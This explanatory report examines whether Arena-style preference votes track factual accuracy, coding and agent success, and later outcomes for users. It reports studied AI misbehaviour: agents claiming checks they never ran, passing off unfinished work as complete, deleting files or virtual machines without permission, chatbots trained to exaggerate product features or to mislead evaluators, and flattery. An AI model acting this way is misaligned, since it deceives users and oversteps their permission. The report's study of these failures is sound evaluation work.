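The factuality scores don't count errors that can't be checked against evidence on the web. Arena gives the example of a model that claims to have run software tests when it ran none. The scores also miss a summary that misrepresents a visitor's private document.

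Finally, the audit covers far fewer battles than the votes do, so margins of error tend to widen as the weight of factuality rises.

### Hallucination tests by Giskard and Google

Models sometimes present invented information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, measures this with its Phare test. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French state investment bank Bpifrance help fund the project. The funding doesn't seem to have led to flattering results for Google. In another part of the test, all of Google's models except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half of the attempts to bypass their safety rules.

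*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) uses questions based on material in English, French and Spanish, including news articles, Wikipedia pages and satire. Some questions ask for ordinary facts, and others contain a false premise that the model should notice. When one question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, a model named Italy and invented a secret agreement between the two governments. Three language models compare each answer with a reference answer or an explanation of the false premise, and decide by majority. The researchers also reviewed about 100 outputs for each task by hand.

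In April 2025, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presented the first results, which suggested that the models ranked highest on LMArena were not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. That December, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported in more detail that Arena scores strongly predicted accuracy on ordinary factual questions but had almost no relation to how well a model resisted false premises. Berenstein suggests that people prefer models that do not contradict them.

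This is plausible, but the result alone doesn't establish it. If voters punished corrections and nothing else mattered, the correlation would be negative. It could be near zero because stronger models are better at noticing false premises but lose votes when they point them out, or because the skill has little to do with what most visitors ask. One direct test would be to show visitors two equally good answers, only one of which corrects their mistake, and count the votes. Berenstein's post is also inconsistent, because its summary lists resistance to misinformation among the areas where more capable models do better.

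The Phare and Arena results on ordinary facts seem to conflict. Berenstein calls the Arena score a strong predictor of accuracy, while Arena found only a weak correlation. This could partly be because Phare uses the same questions for every model, whereas Arena checks whatever claims each model makes. A knowledgeable model that attempts a detailed answer can therefore make more errors in Arena's check than a cautious model that says little. The results also come from different generations of models, and Phare's list included older models, which may have widened the range of ability and raised the correlation.

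The Phare experiments also bear on style control. Le Jeune and colleagues found that instructions to answer briefly reduced resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, with a significant effect in 11 of 17 models. Dora explains that a good correction usually takes more words than a false answer. Removing the advantage of longer answers could therefore remove some of the credit for correcting a false premise. Models also debunked false claims up to 15% less often when users stated them with confidence, so two visitors could receive answers of different accuracy from the same model.

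Google's own test, FACTS, covers questions about images, facts recalled from memory, answers found with a search tool and answers based on a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that a Google model leads the ranking and that the memory questions use Wikipedia as the source of truth. On Arena, by contrast, Gemini models lose points or stay level when factuality counts for more. The two results are compatible, because a model can be more accurate than most others and still fall if voters had ranked it even higher. They also cover different models and tasks, so a proper comparison would require scores for the same model versions on both lists.

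## Success at coding and agent tasks

An answer can be accurate and still not do what the user needed. Programming offers the best data on whether the models that win votes also complete tasks, because programmers use models every day and anyone can run the code to see what it does.

### Choosing code inside the editor

Copilot Arena moved the comparison from Arena's website into the code editor Visual Studio Code. As a programmer typed, an extension showed two models' suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other in random order. The programmer could press Tab to accept the upper one, press Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counted as a vote. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes on ten models from 1,642 people in three months. The research team included several of Chatbot Arena's founders.

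The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding prompts and 0.48 with its general ranking. Its correlations with three coding tests (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) were between −0.15 and 0.10. Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback probably reflects something that such tests don't measure.

The Copilot Arena paper attributes the difference in rankings mainly to differences in the tasks. All three tests use only Python and English, and many coding tests consist of puzzles from competitions or job interviews. Copilot Arena's users worked in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of their work was algorithm design, the category closest to such puzzles. Most users needed code that fitted between existing lines, a task found in only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Small models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rank higher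 on the tests than with programmers, perhaps because their training included too many competition-style problems.

The team split the votes by task and by programming language, then compared win rates to find out which differences mattered. The win rate changed by more than about 17 percentage points between website work and algorithm design in 14 of the 45 pairs of models, but it changed that much between Python and other languages in only three pairs. This supports the explanation, but chance probably produced some of the changes. If 18% of the votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 46, which gives a single win rate a margin of error of about 14 points.

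The correlations are also uncertain because they rest on only ten models. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is −0.02 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.62, and −0.57 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.10. The study therefore can't establish that programmers' choices agree better with Chatbot Arena than with the tests. The small number of models is a bigger problem than random variation in the votes, since the published margins of error imply a reliability of about 0.95.

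Programmers accepted the upper suggestion in 86% of votes. Because the order was random, this habit favoured no model, but it narrowed the gaps between them. Suppose that 72% of votes went to the upper suggestion automatically and the other 28% depended on the code. The upper suggestion would then win 86% of the votes, and a model that won 55% of all its votes would have won 68% of those that depended on the code. The real habit was probably less automatic, since programmers took a median of six seconds to accept the upper suggestion and nine to accept the lower. The published gaps are certainly small. By the paper's formula, the first model would beat the last in about 55% of votes. (The margins of error are too narrow for that formula and fit a base-10 scale better, on which the figure would be 62%.)

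Accepting a suggestion is closer to real use than voting on a website, because the programmer puts the code into their own work. But the ranking doesn't reflect whether the code ran, or whether the programmer deleted it a minute later. Chi and colleagues propose measuring how long accepted code survives. Votes were also rare, at about one for every 390 suggestions. Pairs that the programmer ignored didn't count, so a model that made mostly useless suggestions was penalized only when the programmer accepted its opponent's.

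### How Agent Arena compares models

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard called Agent Arena. In Agent Mode, a user hands over a whole job, such as building a website or analysing a company's finances. A language model called the orchestrator plans the work and decides when to use tools such as web search or the command line. The user works with the same agent throughout, sometimes for hundreds of turns, instead of choosing between two answers. The platform picks the orchestrator at random for each session and, according to an Arena help page (2026), doesn't reveal which model it was, even after the user gives feedback.

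The random choice matters because people who could choose might give their hardest jobs to the strongest models, which would then fail more often and look worse than they are. With random assignment, every model receives a similar mix of jobs and users. Arena calls its method causal tracing and calculates a "net improvement" for each model:

net improvement = weighted average result in the model's sessions − weighted average result in all sessions

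session weight = chance of drawing its model if all models were equally likely / actual chance of drawing it

If there are four models and the platform gives a new one 40% of sessions instead of 25%, each of the new model's sessions gets a weight of 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. This keeps the new model from dominating the overall average. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

Net improvements from different months are not directly comparable, because a model's figure depends on which other models are included. Suppose users confirm success in 70% of tasks with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The average is 60%, so A's net improvement is +10 points. If a fourth model with 80% is added, the average rises to 65% and A's net improvement falls to +5 points, although A's success rate has not changed.

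In the launch ranking of 18 models, reproduced in a bilingual copy of the announcement by Arena, GPT-5.5 at its high setting led with +10.7% and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. These figures average several signals, so +10.7% doesn't mean GPT-5.5 completed 10.7% more tasks. By 13 August the ranking had grown to cover 49 models and nearly 1.8 million sessions, and Claude Opus 5 led with +12.19% (Arena (2026)). Claude Opus 5.5 scored +20.35% in a later ranking by Arena, but by then Arena had changed the pool of models and the definitions of two signals.

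Agent Arena covers much more than code. In one week before the launch, users submitted 160,480 tasks, of which about 26% involved writing or debugging code. The rest included research, planning, documents and images. Arena now publishes a separate index for coding.

The platform may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail and break the session, which could weaken the random comparison. Unless Arena counts such a session as a failure of the first model, the comparison could leave out some of an unreliable model's worst results.

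### What the signals record

The index gives equal weight to four signals, three of which depend on how the user reacted. The fourth mainly concerns what the agent did.

| Signal | What Arena records | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task Completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User's opinion |
| Praise vs Complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User's opinion |
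| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's responses or has to correct them | User's reaction |
| Bash Reliability | How often the agent's commands fail through its own fault | Agent's behaviour, assessed by a language model |

Bash is a language for typing commands to a computer. At launch, a fifth signal recorded whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist. It also measured behaviour, but it is not among the current four.

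Three quarters of the index rests on users' reactions, although Arena describes this ranking as going "far beyond human preference". These reactions should be better informed than most votes in a battle, because someone who has worked with an agent for an hour may have opened the website or run the program. But a user may approve an online shop because it looks right and the buttons work, without noticing that it stores customers' passwords unprotected.

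Bash Reliability doesn't depend on the user's judgement, but it doesn't measure success either, because an agent can run every command without an error and still build the wrong thing. The metric is also of little use for evaluating jobs that don't need the command line, which agents used in only 41.1% of sessions in the week before the launch.

Users' actions after they get a result would be another useful sign. The launch entry in Arena's changelog mentions file downloads and retries among the signals, but neither is listed among those that count towards the ranking. Users made over 50,000 downloads in that week. Downloading a file takes more effort than giving a compliment, though it doesn't prove success, since people may download a program to find out whether it works.

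Task Completion could also mislead if users click more often after some outcomes than others. Suppose model A completes 60 of 100 tasks and model B completes 52. Half the users click "approve" after a success with either model. Half also click "disapprove" after a failure by A, but only a quarter do so after a failure by B, because B's unfinished work looks finished. A receives 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a measured success rate of 60%. B receives 26 approvals and 12 disapprovals, a measured rate of 68%, and ranks above A. Random assignment does not prevent this error, because users decide whether to click after they see the model's work.

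Agents sometimes make unfinished work look complete. When users asked for several things at once, agents covered every part in 58% of cases, left a part incomplete in 34% and dropped one without saying so in 8% (Arena). Arena now tracks false claims of completion in its separate Alignment Index.

### Two signals that rewarded repair

At launch, the bash signal counted how many attempts an agent needed to recover after a failed command. Suppose two agents each run 100 commands. One makes two errors and needs three attempts to recover from each, while the other makes 20 errors and recovers from each in one attempt. The second agent scored better on the old measure. Since 12 October 2026, the signal has counted failures per command, which gives the first agent a failure rate of 2% and the second 20%.

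Steerability had a similar fault. It measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Since 30 September, Arena has assessed every response it can judge and penalised repeated corrections more heavily than single ones.

The old definitions also lost part of the benefit of random assignment, which made jobs comparable between models across all sessions but not necessarily across the sessions that contained an error. If a strong model fails only on very hard jobs and a weak one also fails on easy jobs, the strong model has harder repairs to make. Including sessions without errors removes this problem.

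Arena also changed how it detects failed commands. Its earlier, simple rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors hidden in longer commands. A language model now examines the purpose and outcome of each command. This probably makes the signal more accurate, but the signal is no longer a plain count of what the computer reported, and the language model could misread one model's commands more often than another's. According to Arena, many models moved when the new definition took effect.

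### The agent and text rankings in November 2026

Arena's most recent text leaderboard and *Coding Index* (2026) are both dated 22 November. The index draws on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models. Six models appear in the same setting in the top 15 on both the text leaderboard and the index's Task Completion signal.

| Model | Text leaderboard | Coding index | Task Completion in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
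| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | below 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Among these six models, Spearman's rho between the text leaderboard and the coding index is −0.26, and with Task Completion it is −0.09. Neither figure is a good estimate of overall agreement, because there are only six models and all are near the top of both lists (the interval for the first figure runs from −0.88 to 0.70).

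Based on Arena's published text scores, Claude Fable 5.2 would win about 46% of decisive votes against Gemini 4 Carbon. On the coding index, Fable leads Carbon by 196 points and every other model by at least 107. The index uses a different method, so its points don't translate into win rates. But a buyer who chose a coding agent by its text leaderboard rank would have passed over the model that did best with users in actual coding sessions.

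OpenAI's models show the largest gap between the two lists. They hold six of the top 15 places on the coding index and none of the top 15 on the text leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra is on both lists at its maximum reasoning effort, so a difference in effort doesn't explain why its rank differs.

The subject of the prompts probably explains less of the disagreement than the number of steps in the task. Gemini 4 Carbon still comes first, with 1,549 points, when Arena counts only text votes on software and IT prompts. But a battle usually rewards one good answer, while an agent has to stay on task through many steps. For example, a request to repair a program tests more than a question about why it fails, because the agent also has to find the right files, make the change and check the result.

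The signals also rank the models differently. On Task Completion, which is based on users confirming that tasks are finished, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1,346 points, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Opus 5.5 with 1,334, all at their maximum settings. Fable's large lead on the index must therefore come from the other three signals. Users may have praised it more, had to correct it less or seen fewer failed commands. If the index is the plain average of the four signals, as the help page describes, Fable averages about 1,537 points on those three and Sonnet about 1,323.

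The median coding task cost $33.11 and took about an hour with Fable 5.2, while it cost $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet's 8-point lead on Task Completion may be too small to put it ahead with confidence, but it gives no sign that the more expensive model finishes more work. The price difference therefore matters a good deal to a user who only wants the job done. For a user who has to supervise the agent, Fable may still be worth the price because it needs fewer corrections.

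Among the 12 models in the top 15 on both the coding index and Task Completion, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Some of that agreement is automatic because Task Completion makes up a quarter of the index. Even so, Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranks 10th on Task Completion but only 18th on the index.

### Websites judged by sight and code judged by tests

Arena also holds battles between websites that models build at a visitor's request. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a model needs to create an appealing application that works as the user intended, so the vote combines appearance and function. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for full-stack applications, which include the parts that run behind the visible page.

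People can judge a website much better by trying it than by reading its code in a chat. They can click a button and quickly see whether it does anything, but they are less likely to try entering a date in the wrong format or having two people edit the same record at once. A test can check such cases every time, for every model, but it can't measure whether the page is pleasant to use unless its designers find a way to score that.

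SWE-bench became the best-known test of this second kind. It gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a fault or missing feature. The model changes the code, and a program runs tests to check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else. Because the result is pass or fail, a nearly correct change gets no credit. Chi and colleagues consider votes better in this respect, since a programmer can still use code that needs a small correction.

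Later tests ask for longer work. The firm Artificial Analysis combines three of them in equal parts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*:

| Test | Work | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software development jobs | 113 | A program checks the changed code |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on the command line | 66 | A set of tests |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Questions about a software project | 124 | Pass or fail for a written answer |

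The third test grades explanations, so a third of the index doesn't depend on working code. The tests also have few tasks. A model that solves 60% of 113 tasks has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points, and with 66 tasks the margin is up to 12. Models attempt every task three times, which reduces the effect of luck on each task's result but not the effect of which tasks the designers happened to choose.

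Arena's coding index records how users reacted to work they had requested, whereas this one records whether a model passed prepared tasks. A fair comparison would also require running the model with the same software in both. Arena's code leaderboard, for example, lists GPT-5.6 Sol working through Codex, OpenAI's coding program, as a separate entry. If a model does well on a test with one set of tools and badly with users on another, the tools may be responsible.

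### When the tests are faulty

Human judgment affects tests that run code as well as votes, because people write the tests and can make mistakes. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified (February 2026) and the harder SWE-bench Pro (July 2026) found many tasks with faulty tests, even though people had already screened the tasks in Verified. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks in general, while the gap between the top models is shrinking.

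A faulty test can reject a correct solution, for instance because it calls a function by a name that the task didn't specify. It can also accept a wrong solution because it omits the case in which the program fails. As with voters' errors, how much these faults distort a comparison with Arena depends on whether they affect all models equally.

Tests that reject correct solutions, whichever model wrote them, add noise to a benchmark and lower its maximum possible correlation with Arena. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which model A can solve 80% and model B 76%, but 100 of the tasks have such tests. On average, A then scores 64% and B 60.8%. The order stays the same, but the benchmark has in effect shrunk to 400 tasks, and the chance that B scores higher by luck rises from about 6% to about 9%. The faulty tests also cap the score at 80%, so a model that scores 85% must have passed some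 tests that an ordinary correct solution would fail.

Now suppose that B's training data included some of the original solutions, and B reproduces the function names that the faulty tests expect. B passes 30 of the 100 faulty tasks, while A passes 5 by luck.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved among 400 sound tasks | 320 | 304 |
| Passed among 100 faulty tasks | 5 | 30 |
| Total score | 65.0% | 66.8% |

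B now ranks first, although A solved more of the sound tasks. If Arena's users prefer A, a researcher who trusts the benchmark will report that the users were wrong. The fault can also hide a real disagreement. If users preferred B only because its websites looked better, the benchmark would seem to support their choice.

Removing the faulty tasks and recalculating the scores would show how much of a disagreement they caused. If A and B changed places, the benchmark was at fault; otherwise, researchers would have to look for another cause, such as different tasks, different tools or users who overlooked errors. An audit focused on tasks that models usually fail will find more tests that reject correct solutions than a random sample would, but it may miss tests that accept wrong ones.

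The audits of the two SWE-bench versions don't explain the low correlations in the Copilot Arena study, which used other tests. Those tests could also have faults, but the programmers' habit of pressing Tab and the small number of models are known weaknesses of the study itself. To find out which ranking was more accurate, someone would have to run the suggestions that programmers accepted in the finished projects and count how many worked.

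## Consequences that appear after the vote

A programmer can run code minutes after receiving it, but someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, or how to settle a quarrel with a sister, may need weeks to find out whether the answer was good. Arena counts the vote long before then. Some researchers have therefore asked people for their judgement twice, before and after they learned the result. Others have measured what people decided to do after talking to a chatbot.

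### What a voter could have known

In the ibuprofen example, a more careful voter would have avoided the mistake by looking up the combination and finding the warning. Other facts exist, but the visitor can't look them up. For instance, weak kidneys make the combination more dangerous, and people can have them without knowing it until a blood test. And if a visitor asks whether to join a small company, they have no way to check that it will lose its main customer next spring.

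Bad luck of this last kind is a poor reason to mark down an answer in a single case. Suppose advice A works for 90% of people and advice B for 80%, and of two people in the same situation, one follows A and the other follows B. A works and B fails in 18% of such pairs, and the reverse happens in 8%. Someone who judged only by results would therefore prefer the worse advice in 31% of the pairs where only one piece of advice works (8 of every 26). Outcomes are a better standard than first impressions only when researchers average them over many people.

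A visitor also follows only one answer. If the ibuprofen does no harm, the visitor still doesn't know what would have happened after a call to the pharmacist, so a later vote on the same two answers would compare a real result with an imagined one.

### Ratings before and after a purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a situation in which the chatbot had the relevant facts and the customer did not. They suspected that ordinary RLHF, which trains a chatbot towards highly rated answers, also teaches it to raise people's hopes. A rating given straight after a conversation can only reflect what the person expects to happen. In simplified form, they distinguish two values:

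value expected after the conversation = Σ b(s) × U(s)

value with hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking a certain feature, and U(s) is the value of the customer's choice in that state. The probability b(s) is how likely the customer believes s to be after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability of s under a model of the world that was not given the conversation.

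Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 0.8 to them, and buying one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot convinces them that a set is 90% likely to have 8K, the purchase seems to be worth 0.62. If the real probability is 20%, it is worth −0.64. The chatbot can raise the apparent value by exaggerating, but not the real value. An Arena voter comparing two pieces of advice is in the same position as this customer before the purchase.

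To test the idea, the team built three simulated advice services: a shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In each conversation, the customer could choose one of three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who chose nothing scored 0, and one whose choice lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option cost $800 scored 0.8.

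The training used a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, instead of people. It simulated the customer, predicted the results of each decision and compared pairs of conversations, giving 10,000 training comparisons for each service. One version of the chatbot learned from verdicts made right after the conversation, and another from verdicts made once the simulated customer had learned something about the result. With immediate verdicts, the shop chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose throughout training while the customers' benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With the later verdicts, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

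Liang and colleagues then tested the two shop chatbots with 200 people recruited through Prolific, 100 for each chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and these choices were used to calculate the rate of regret.

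| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the result, participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, although customers of the first were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing. The fall in satisfaction from 3.74 to 2.65 probably understates buyers' disappointment, because the ratings include people who bought nothing and so had no new information before their second rating.

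Each participant used only one chatbot, so how a vote between the two might have gone can only be estimated from the ratings. If ratings followed normal distributions with the published averages and spreads, the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts would get the higher rating in about 51% of random pairs before the result and 29% after it. On Arena's scale, this would be a change from a 10-point lead to a deficit of about 157 points.

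Participants' satisfaction before the result was significantly correlated with their actual benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not for the other chatbot (p = 0.47). If the calculation used all 100 participants per chatbot, the correlations were about 0.34 and 0.07. So even with the more truthful chatbot, participants' first impressions only modestly predicted how well they had done.

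The outcomes in this second test were also simulated, since nobody paid for or received a television. Participants learned from a message whether the item met a requirement the researchers had given them. The test used prepared chatbot replies and covered ten shopping scenarios. Unlike real shoppers, who could open the product page, customers in the test had no way to check a claim, which made exaggeration unusually profitable. The experiment is good evidence that people can be equally satisfied with chatbots that lead to very different results, but it can't show how often this happens in Arena's battles.

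The harm from immediate verdicts did not clearly spread beyond shopping, either. On a set of tests for invented information, the original model averaged 0.44. After shop training, it averaged 0.43 with immediate verdicts and 0.50 with hindsight. Liang and colleagues describe the change from 0.44 to 0.43 as a decline, but it is tiny, and the gain with hindsight is larger.

### Training that teaches persuasion

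An earlier experiment found that chatbots could learn to mislead people even about things those people could check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training made the models better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs.

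The evaluators could have found these errors by reading the whole text or testing the program more thoroughly, but they ran out of time, as an Arena visitor might with two long answers. The models of 2026 are much stronger than those in the experiment and may be more accurate, but their mistakes may also be harder to spot.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues removed approval from the training and rewarded the model only for correct answers to reading questions and for programs that passed every test. Accuracy went up, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the training did not reward better explanations, so evaluators often found correct answers unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. A model improved this way could score higher on an exam while its Arena rating stayed level or fell. Voters could fairly mark it down, because a correct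 answer is of limited use if people don't believe it.

A few months later, Liang and colleagues addressed the problem with hindsight training, which tries to correct the feedback instead of replacing it with an answer key. This is useful for advice, which often has no answer key. But a person or model still has to predict what would happen to the user, and a simulated customer may be easier or harder to mislead than a real one.

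### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User approval and expert judgement conflicted over an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and the company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong at OpenAI. The new version had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who received it in trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' response over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

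The company had also begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward in training. It believed that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Like Arena votes, the clicks are judgments people make after reading an answer, although Arena voters compare two answers and ChatGPT users see only one.

Many of the complaints that followed the release came from users, although the story is often told as experts being right and users wrong. A compliment that is pleasant in a single answer can become irritating or worrying when it appears in every conversation for three days. Arena visitors use a model for a few minutes without knowing its name, so their votes contain almost no information about what it is like to use regularly. OpenAI's account is limited as evidence, however, because the company published no figures from the user trials and the testers'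 objection was an impression rather than a measurement.

### Flattery with a cost for someone else

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both how much people liked flattering answers and how the answers affected them. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an answer about it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some participants got a model that readily took their side, and others got one that did not.

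In both experiments, people rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis of the answers, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model mentioned the other person significantly less often and was less likely to bring up that person's perspective. This may explain these shifts, but the explanation still needs its own test.

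Having users vote after they know the outcome would not necessarily correct these ratings. The customer without an 8K television eventually discovers the problem, but someone who never apologises to a sister may remain satisfied with the advice for years. Part of the harm falls on the sister, who has no vote. Researchers who asked users again a month later would therefore miss that harm unless they also asked the other person affected.

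The researchers measured what participants said they were willing to do, and some participants may have apologised anyway. Telling people they are right is sometimes good advice, for example when they feel guilty about setting a reasonable limit. The experiments show an average effect across the conflicts studied, and they can't show which participants should have apologised.

Each participant saw only one model, so it is also unclear how the two models would have done in an Arena battle. A visitor who sees a flattering answer next to a more critical one might notice the flattery, or might enjoy it more because of the contrast. Showing both answers to the same people would settle this, and the result would be more relevant to Arena than ratings of single answers.

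Arena has also found that when agents in its own sessions object to something a user wants, they usually sound firm but rarely hold their position under further pressure, a pattern it calls "bluster". Giving way could please users for the same reason flattery does, but it may also be the right choice, since users sometimes know more about their own project than the agent does.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

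Many medical studies examine which answers people prefer, but far fewer examine how those answers affect decisions. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reviews earlier blinded studies in which health professionals preferred language models' answers to those of physicians, citing clarity, completeness, correctness and empathy. Other studies found that fluent, confident answers were not always correct. The few studies of how such answers affected clinicians' decisions were mostly controlled trials, so they provided little evidence about ordinary practice.

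Members of the public may have more trouble than clinicians using a correct answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere) or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home.

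The team also gave the cases directly to the models:

| Model alone | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure, and the control group named relevant conditions more often.

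Part of the problem was that many participants left out details a doctor would have asked about, which cannot happen when a researcher pastes in the complete case. Models also sometimes suggested a relevant condition among several others, and the participant then picked a wrong one or forgot the right one. A voter could have rated such a conversation as clear and helpful, perhaps justifiably, without reaching the right decision.

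The trial is a weak test of whether a ranking of models holds when real users work with them. Even when tested alone, the models ranked differently on the two tasks, with Llama 3 first at naming conditions and last at choosing the level of care. Three models also have only six possible orders, so a given order would recur by chance one time in six. The comparison with the control group is more informative. Chatbot Arena's voters in 2024 ranked GPT-4o above the other two models, but participants who used it did no better than those who used none of the three.

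Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not reliably predict where real people failed. This is a reason for caution about Liang and colleagues' training results, which depended entirely on simulated customers, though their later test with people found results in the same direction.

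The trial did not measure health outcomes, because the participants were not ill and took no medicine. A sick person might read more carefully, or might be too frightened to read carefully. The trial also used models from 2024. Newer models may ask more of the questions a doctor would ask, but only a new trial with people could establish whether that improves people's decisions.

### Deleted files and checks that never happened

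An agent working on somebody's computer can cause harm during the session without the user seeing it. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 agent sessions. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. Newer generations generally behaved better than older ones.

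The index also covers statements that a model falsely attributes to a source, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. This order does not closely match either of Arena's better-known lists. OpenAI had no model in the top 15 of the November 2026 text leaderboard. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the highest-scoring models for alignment, ranked only 13th at its maximum setting on Arena's coding index of the same date.

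These comparisons involve only a handful of models, different dates and possibly different settings, so they are too limited to establish a correlation. Voters may also care about honesty but rarely have reason to think about it in a chat, where a request for a birthday poem, for example, gives neither model the chance to delete a file.

Users could notice some of these failures much more easily than others. The owner of a missing file may not notice until they need it, which could be that afternoon or the following year. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case from a simulation based on the company's internal traffic. A user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software. The model could not find them and chose three others without asking. It stopped after the user objected, but later acknowledged that unsaved work on one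 of the machines might have been lost.

A false claim of having checked something is harder to detect because the finished work may look the same. Suppose an agent says it tested a payment form when it didn't. The user may never find out if the form works, or may learn from a customer's complaint that it fails for foreign cards. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete though it could have pointed out what was missing, and a user who believes the agent may well click "approve".

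Arena has the data to find out how often this happens. It could measure how often users complained, corrected the agent or approved the task in sessions where the agent made a false claim, and compare those rates with the rates in similar sessions without one. If users approved the task about equally often in both kinds of session, their approval would be nearly useless for detecting this kind of dishonesty. Arena's summary of the index doesn't include these figures, so the findings show that the failures occur but not how many users noticed them.

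Measuring rare failures also requires many sessions. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A model that deleted files without permission in 1% of them would do so about 33 times, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points on the rate. The data could not reliably distinguish it from a model with a rate of 1.3%, even though the second model would delete files without permission in 3,000 more sessions per million.

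### How to link Arena rank to outcomes

As of late November 2026, no published study appears to have compared the Arena ranks of many models with what later happened to their users. The existing experiments vary something else:

| Work | What the researchers compared | Result they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Two trainings of one small model | Benefit from a simulated purchase |
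| Wen and colleagues | Models before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted |
| Cheng and colleagues | A flattering and a less flattering model | Willingness to repair a conflict |
| Bean and colleagues | Three models and a control group | Decisions about written medical cases |
| Arena's Alignment Index | 27 models | Conduct during agent sessions |

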